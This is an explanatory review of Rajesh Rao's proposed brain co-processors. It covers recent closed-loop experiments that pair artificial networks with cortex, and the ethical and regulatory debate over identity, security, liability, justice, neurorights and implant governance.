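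Rao's group has run an artificial network in a live loop with a brain. In *Manipulation of neuronal activity by an artificial spiking neural network* (2025), Mishler, Yun and colleagues connected three or four cells in a monkey's motor cortex to a few artificial neurons on a chip. Spikes from the real cells raised or lowered the voltage of the artificial ones. When an artificial neuron reached its threshold, it fired, and the chip stimulated the cortex after a set delay. The researchers did this three times in one monkey and once in another.

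They set the connections so that an artificial neuron normally fired only after two spikes in quick succession, from 1.1 to 12.6 milliseconds apart depending on the strength of the connection. Adding a hidden layer between input and output made the network more selective. Three different cells firing close together could then trigger a pulse, as could one cell firing twice, but two different cells could not. Some networks also produced feedback loops, in which a pulse made a cell fire and that spike helped trigger another pulse.

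The loop clearly changed the cells' firing times relative to one another. A simple model, built mostly from the cells' spontaneous activity and their responses to random pulses, reproduced these changes well. The researchers ran the model after the experiments, so it has not yet predicted a result in advance. For one experiment, they also had to take the responses to stimulation from the closed-loop data the model was meant to explain. Still, a model like this could do part of the job of an emulator network (EN), at least for a handful of cells.

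The network did not learn, because the researchers set its connections by hand. The monkeys sat in a chair with a smoothie and had no task. In the two experiments with recordings from afterwards, the researchers saw no lasting change. This is unsurprising, since the closed loop ran for only five or ten minutes at a time, while the Neurochip had run for two days.

Mishler and colleagues also found problems that matter for a larger device. In one experiment, each stimulation site excited two of the recorded cells instead of the intended one. In simulations, pulses hid more of the cells' spikes as the network grew. The team also writes that backpropagation, the basis of Rao's main training method, cannot train the connections, delays and pulse strengths in their kind of network, and suggests reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search instead. Rao co-wrote the paper, so this is a change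 in his approach for spiking networks, though backpropagation can train the different type of CPN used in the 2023 simulation.

*An Open-Architecture Dual-Core STM32-Based Neural Interface* (2026) describes a device that runs neural networks to decode fingertip movement. It can also respond to a spike with a pulse in about 189 microseconds, roughly a thousand times faster than sending the signals through a separate computer. But its closed-loop demonstration used the old rule of one pulse for each detected spike, without the neural networks.

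Learning has gone further in the magnetic-stimulation study by Humaidan and colleagues, where a program used people's responses to learn when in a brain rhythm to deliver a pulse. It chose the timing of pulses at a fixed place, a much smaller problem than choosing patterns across many electrodes. Bryan and colleagues built simulated controllers on their forecasting model, and the controllers' decisions about when to stimulate scored about 0.70 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

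Rao acknowledged in 2018 that nobody had validated a neural co-processor in a living brain. Two years later, in the handbook chapter, he described co-processors as "only now beginning to be validated", but he meant the broader category. A brief search in late 2026 found no experiment that paired a living brain with a CPN trained through an EN to reduce behavioural error.

The work with one blind participant that UCSB described comes closest to what Rao proposed. The team trained a network to predict how the visual cortex would respond to stimulation, and used it to find stimulation that would produce a desired response. The target was a pattern of activity in the cortex, so the experiment did not test whether a co-processor can learn from a person's success or failure at a task.

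## The ethical questions Rao raised and his answers

Rao wants society to settle the ethical questions about brain co-processors before companies can sell the devices. In the handbook chapter, he sorts the questions into five groups: health and safety, identity and agency, security and privacy, law, and social justice. He wrote *Brain Co-processors: Ethical and Social Implications* (2023) with Andreas Schönau, who works in the philosophy department at Rao's university. There, they keep the five groups and much of the chapter's wording, but add to several of Rao's answers and drop one.

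### Implants that outlast their makers

Rao expects the most powerful co-processors to require surgery. Each user would have to decide whether an implant performs enough better than a device worn outside the head to justify the added risk. He also mentions side effects, disappointed hopes, and the effects on family and caregivers. In 2020 he raised all of these as questions but did not answer them.

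The 2023 chapter proposes using the experience of people who already have such devices to warn future participants about what they may face. It also discusses abandoned implants. More than 350 blind people with retinal implants learned that the manufacturer had stopped making and supporting the devices. Rao and Schönau suggest that companies build devices from standard parts and include ethicists in the design team from the start. They also suggest right-to-repair laws, open-source designs, and industry standards that would let one company's parts work with another's. Pacemaker manufacturers agreed on voluntary standards of this kind in the 1980s, and one maker of cochlear implants ensures that each new sound processor works with all its old implants.

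These measures would keep the hardware working, but a neural co-processor's networks also need regular retraining. If the company closed, a patient could be left with working electrodes and a co-processor network (CPN) that gradually suited the brain less well. Anyone who took over the retraining would need the trained networks, the patient's recordings and the skill to use them. Companies could deposit the networks and recordings with a hospital in advance, though neither chapter proposes this. Removing the device might not restore the patient's original condition if it had changed connections in the brain, as Rao hopes it will.

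### Who is acting

A co-processor may change how its user behaves over the years, and with it the user's sense of identity. Some users may also feel that they have given up control to the device. Rao calls dealing with these threats a critical requirement for future co-processors, but does not propose a way to do it. The 2023 chapter adds that a loss of agency also affects authenticity, privacy, trust and responsibility. The only remedy it offers is to study what kinds of control users experience.

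Goering, Klein and colleagues (2021) examine the problem more closely in *Recommendations for Responsible Development and Application of Neurotechnologies*. The paper grew out of a three-day workshop in 2017, and its lead author, Sara Goering, also works at the University of Washington. They define agency as the ability to make and communicate choices, often through action, and distinguish it from the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts. A person reaching with a robotic arm may feel fully in charge while the arm's program does much of the steering.

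One person receiving deep brain stimulation for depression could no longer tell "what's me and what's the depression, and what's the stimulator". Goering and colleagues expect making these distinctions to be especially difficult with closed-loop devices, because people cannot feel what their brains are doing.

Rao's training method could make this worse. If the cost function measures only how close the hand gets to its target, every accurate reach counts as a success, however little the user contributed. To protect agency, designers would have to include it in the cost function, perhaps by penalising stimulation when the user is not trying to move. They would first need a way to measure it, and the user's own impression is unreliable. For a paralysed person, regaining movement may still be worth some uncertainty about who moved the hand. Goering and colleagues point out that the same devices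 can restore agency people had lost.

### Intruders, and the device's own goal

Rao's most alarming examples concern security. Criminals, terrorists, companies, spies or the police might intercept wireless signals from the brain, which he calls "brain tapping". Someone who hijacked the stimulation might force the user to commit a crime or sign a will. An attacker with access to memory areas might erase memories or write false ones, and a computer virus might impair the user's thinking.

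Rao proposes making such attacks illegal, with severe punishments, and developing encryption with much stronger guarantees than today's. He wants these safeguards in place before co-processors are widely used. Rao and Schönau add that engineers should consider security while designing the device. They also want developers to find out what users want to share and what they want to keep private, since rules that ignore these preferences could restrict the people they are meant to protect.

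Theft of brain signals is a nearer threat than forcing a person to sign a will, because recorded signals already exist, while forcing a signature would take far finer control than the experiments on people have achieved. Goering and colleagues note that psychologists have implanted false memories of childhood events just by talking to people and showing them pictures. Goering and colleagues think brain devices may be easier to regulate than conversation, because an implant is a distinct and obvious intervention that a person can refuse.

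Encryption keeps outsiders from intercepting a co-processor's signals, but it does not determine whose goal the cost function serves. Delgado's implant made a monkey withdrawn while working exactly as he had designed it. Rao includes "commercial enterprises" among the possible interceptors, but a manufacturer would not need to intercept anything. Even if every transmission were secure, it could train an entertainment device to maximise viewing time or to increase the brain's own reward signals.

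Many digital products already exploit reward mechanisms to keep people using them. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* that consumer devices could use brain data to do the same. Rao's proposals contain no safeguard against this. One option would be to require companies to disclose what a device optimises and to get the user's agreement before changing that objective.

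### Who pays for an accident

If a co-processor moves a paralysed man's arm and the arm hits a visitor, a court may be unable to tell whether the man intended the movement or the program produced it, because the device learns. In 2020 Rao suggested that users could sign a waiver freeing the company from liability for everything except manufacturing defects, or that courts could keep panels of AI experts to investigate whether the company's algorithm was at fault.

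The waiver puts all the responsibility on a person whose control over the device, as Rao had acknowledged a page earlier, may be in doubt. It also binds only the person who signs it, so it would not bind the visitor. In the European Union it would be largely unenforceable, because the Product Liability Directive of 1985 already barred producers from using contracts to avoid liability for injuries caused by defective products.

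Rao and Schönau drop the waiver. They describe a "responsibility gap", in which it is unclear whether the user, the device, the manufacturer or the software developer should be held responsible for an unintended result. They propose finding out what users can control, then holding trained users fully responsible for actions they can reasonably be expected to carry out, much as the law treats licensed drivers.

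This is fairer to users, but it still frees the company from liability except for manufacturing defects. The comparison with driving does not support that exemption, since a car maker can be liable for a dangerous design even when a licensed driver is at the wheel. Unlike a car, a co-processor also keeps changing how it responds to its user, so someone who trained with one in January might have a substantially different one by June.

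The 2023 chapter also keeps the expert panels, but proposes them alongside the exemption instead of as an alternative to it. A panel could therefore find that an algorithm caused an injury for which the company was not liable. The proposal works only if courts treat a badly trained network as a manufacturing defect, and the chapter does not address whether they should.

*Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, a journal editorial, describes a German survey by Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues in which respondents strongly supported holding users responsible for actions performed through a brain-computer interface. In another study, the same researchers found that users tended to deny responsibility, at least for actions that failed or did harm. Some may have been making excuses, and others may have accurately reported a lack of control. A log of the device's activity would help a court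 only partly, because it would show which signals the CPN received but not whether they expressed an intention.

### The unaugmented, and children

Rao fears that co-processors for healthy people could divide society into "haves" and "have-nots". Rich parents might have their children implanted early to give them an advantage. He proposes that governments subsidise basic co-processors for people who cannot afford them, as some countries do with education and healthcare.

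A subsidy would help people who want a co-processor but cannot afford one. It would not close the gap between a basic model and the best one, or help people who prefer to live without a co-processor, whom Rao also mentions. It might leave them worse off, because employers could more easily expect everyone to have one. Bublitz and colleagues compare this pressure to doping in sport, where competitors may accept harm to their health to keep up.

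*Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a 2025 literature review, found that justice was the ethical issue discussed most often but that concrete recommendations on it were scarce. Authors more often proposed regulations to address their concerns about safety and privacy. Rao's proposed subsidy is unusually specific by comparison, although he doesn't give a price or define "basic".

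Rao asks whether parents may choose a child's augmentations, whether they may refuse them and leave the child at a disadvantage, and whether augmented children should have separate schools. He leaves these questions open. Bublitz and colleagues would ban implantable consumer devices for children. A ban would spare parents the choice as long as other families obeyed it, but Rao expects the rules on co-processors to differ between countries, as drug laws do. Wealthy families could then travel for the operation.

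Rao's five groups of questions don't include bias, which Goering and colleagues treat as one of their four main areas, with identity and agency, privacy, and enhancement. The omission matters for his design because he would start an emulator network with data from other people. If those data came mostly from young men, for example, the device might work less well for older women, who would then need more stimulation to correct it.

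### New rights or better product rules

Goering and colleagues recommend international summits to agree on guidelines, new protections for brain data, including "neurorights", methods for preventing bias, and public guidelines for distributing devices safely and fairly. One of the group, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, has led the campaign for neurorights. The five rights it proposes cover personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias. In an August 2026 interview for La Prensa's *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología*, Yuste still argued that legal protection for mental privacy was indispensable.

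In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argues that the campaign for new neurorights should stop. He accepts that brain devices can violate human rights, but argues that existing rights are deliberately broad enough to cover threats their drafters did not foresee. He thinks adding a right for each new worry would weaken them all, and he finds it hard to identify a legal case whose outcome the proposed rights would change. Strict control of brain data might also obstruct useful research, and a strong right to mental privacy might keep evidence from the courts. He attributes part of the proposed rights' appeal to "brain overclaim", the habit of expecting neuroscience to overturn other fields.

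Geneva Academy's *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (2026), by contrast, argues that the right to privacy needs fundamental re-examination because existing legal frameworks were not designed for direct access to thoughts, emotions and memories. Bublitz's reply to this kind of argument is persuasive about rights, since a general right to privacy does not need to mention electrodes to cover them. But somebody still has to work out what that right requires of a manufacturer.

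Three years later, Bublitz was the lead author of the call for a moratorium, which would keep implantable non-medical devices off the market until regulators had a proper way to test their effects on the mind. In this "Mental Impact Assessment", researchers would look for subtle changes in thought, emotion and behaviour during realistic use before a device went on sale. Monitoring would continue afterwards, since some effects appear only when many people use a product for a long time.

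The two positions are compatible because he thinks the gap lies in ordinary regulation. Bublitz and colleagues admit that moratoria have a mixed record and that developing the assessment may take years. They also worry that its cost could drive out smaller companies, and suggest public funding. The assessment would address Rao's concerns about identity more directly than anything he proposes, although a test before sale cannot fully predict how a device that keeps learning will behave.

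### The rules that exist now

Rao hoped his list would contribute to an internationally accepted code of regulations and ethics for co-processors. *On Neurorights* describes an earlier recommendation, issued by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2019, as the first international standard for governing neurotechnology. The recommendation is aimed mainly at industry and includes provisions on mental privacy and cognitive liberty, a person's freedom to control their own mind. By 2023, nearly 40 governments had committed to its nine principles, according to *Neuroethics guidance documents*.

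UNESCO's member states went further in November 2025 and adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It calls for protecting mental privacy and brain data, and advises against non-medical use by children. Like the OECD's principles, it does not bind governments. *Cognitive frontiers*, from December 2025, describes a growing number of such non-binding instruments and the first national laws. Chile has amended its constitution to protect brain activity, and in 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive categories in their privacy laws.

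| Rao's concern | Rules that apply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | Medical-device law; in the EU, also strict rules for non-medical brain stimulators worn outside the body | Specific rules for non-medical implants |
| Identity and agency | The right to mental integrity in European and American human rights treaties; the OECD's provisions on cognitive liberty | How far the right to mental integrity extends |
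| Security and privacy | The right to privacy; data protection law; state laws on neural data | Weak enforcement; data laws do not control what stimulation does to the brain |
| Law | General product safety and liability law | How to divide blame between a user and a learning device |
| Social justice | OECD and UNESCO principles | Who pays, and for what |

The rules are most detailed on data because most consumer products read from the brain, and a law on neural data governs what happens to the readings. A co-processor also writes to the brain, which could cause many of the harms that worry Rao, from hijacked movements to altered memories. Bublitz and colleagues conclude that no country has clear, specific and appropriate rules for non-medical implants. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration might claim authority over these implants because they require surgery, but it has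 issued no specific regulations.

Who owns the implant is another open question, which Rao does not raise. Bublitz and colleagues argue that an implant closely integrated with the brain may legally become part of the body. Since nobody may own another person's body parts, the company might lose the right to control the device or charge a monthly subscription for it. This would strengthen the patient's position if the company closed or wanted to change the device's goal, but it could make companies less willing to maintain software they no longer controlled.

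### Rao's view in 2026

The Spanish news agency EFE interviewed Rao in October 2026, during a conference in Madrid on how biological intelligence works. In the interview, which La Prensa published in Panama as *Cerebros conectados* (2026), he predicted that people's brains would one day connect to their phones and tablets. He said interfaces would first restore lost functions and then take people beyond normal human abilities. He expected such devices to be "revolutionary and dangerous at the same time" and wanted governments to provide ethical guidelines for them.

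Rao thinks people will begin to see these augmenting interfaces within a decade. This recent forecast covers interfaces that enhance ability, whether or not they are co-processors. His 2020 estimate of "the next few decades, if not sooner" covered co-processors of every kind, including medical ones, so the recent forecast is not simply a shortened version of it.

The new forecast is still the bolder of the two, because Rao and Schönau expected medical co-processors to reach the market before any others. The forecast is plausible if a headset that lets a healthy person operate a phone counts as augmentation. It looks much too early for an implanted co-processor that learns to improve a healthy brain, because researchers have not yet shown that one can restore a patient's lost ability through trial and error. Rao told EFE that most advances still require an implant, and that surgery carries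 risks and puts patients off. Healthy people have even less reason to accept surgery.

Rao also hopes that a better understanding of the brain will lead to new kinds of AI that do not threaten humanity. These systems would work more like a brain than today's AI, which learns from huge collections of data. They would understand what people intend, interact with them and extend their abilities. But resembling the brain would not by itself make them safe, because people use their own skill at understanding intentions to deceive as well as to help.
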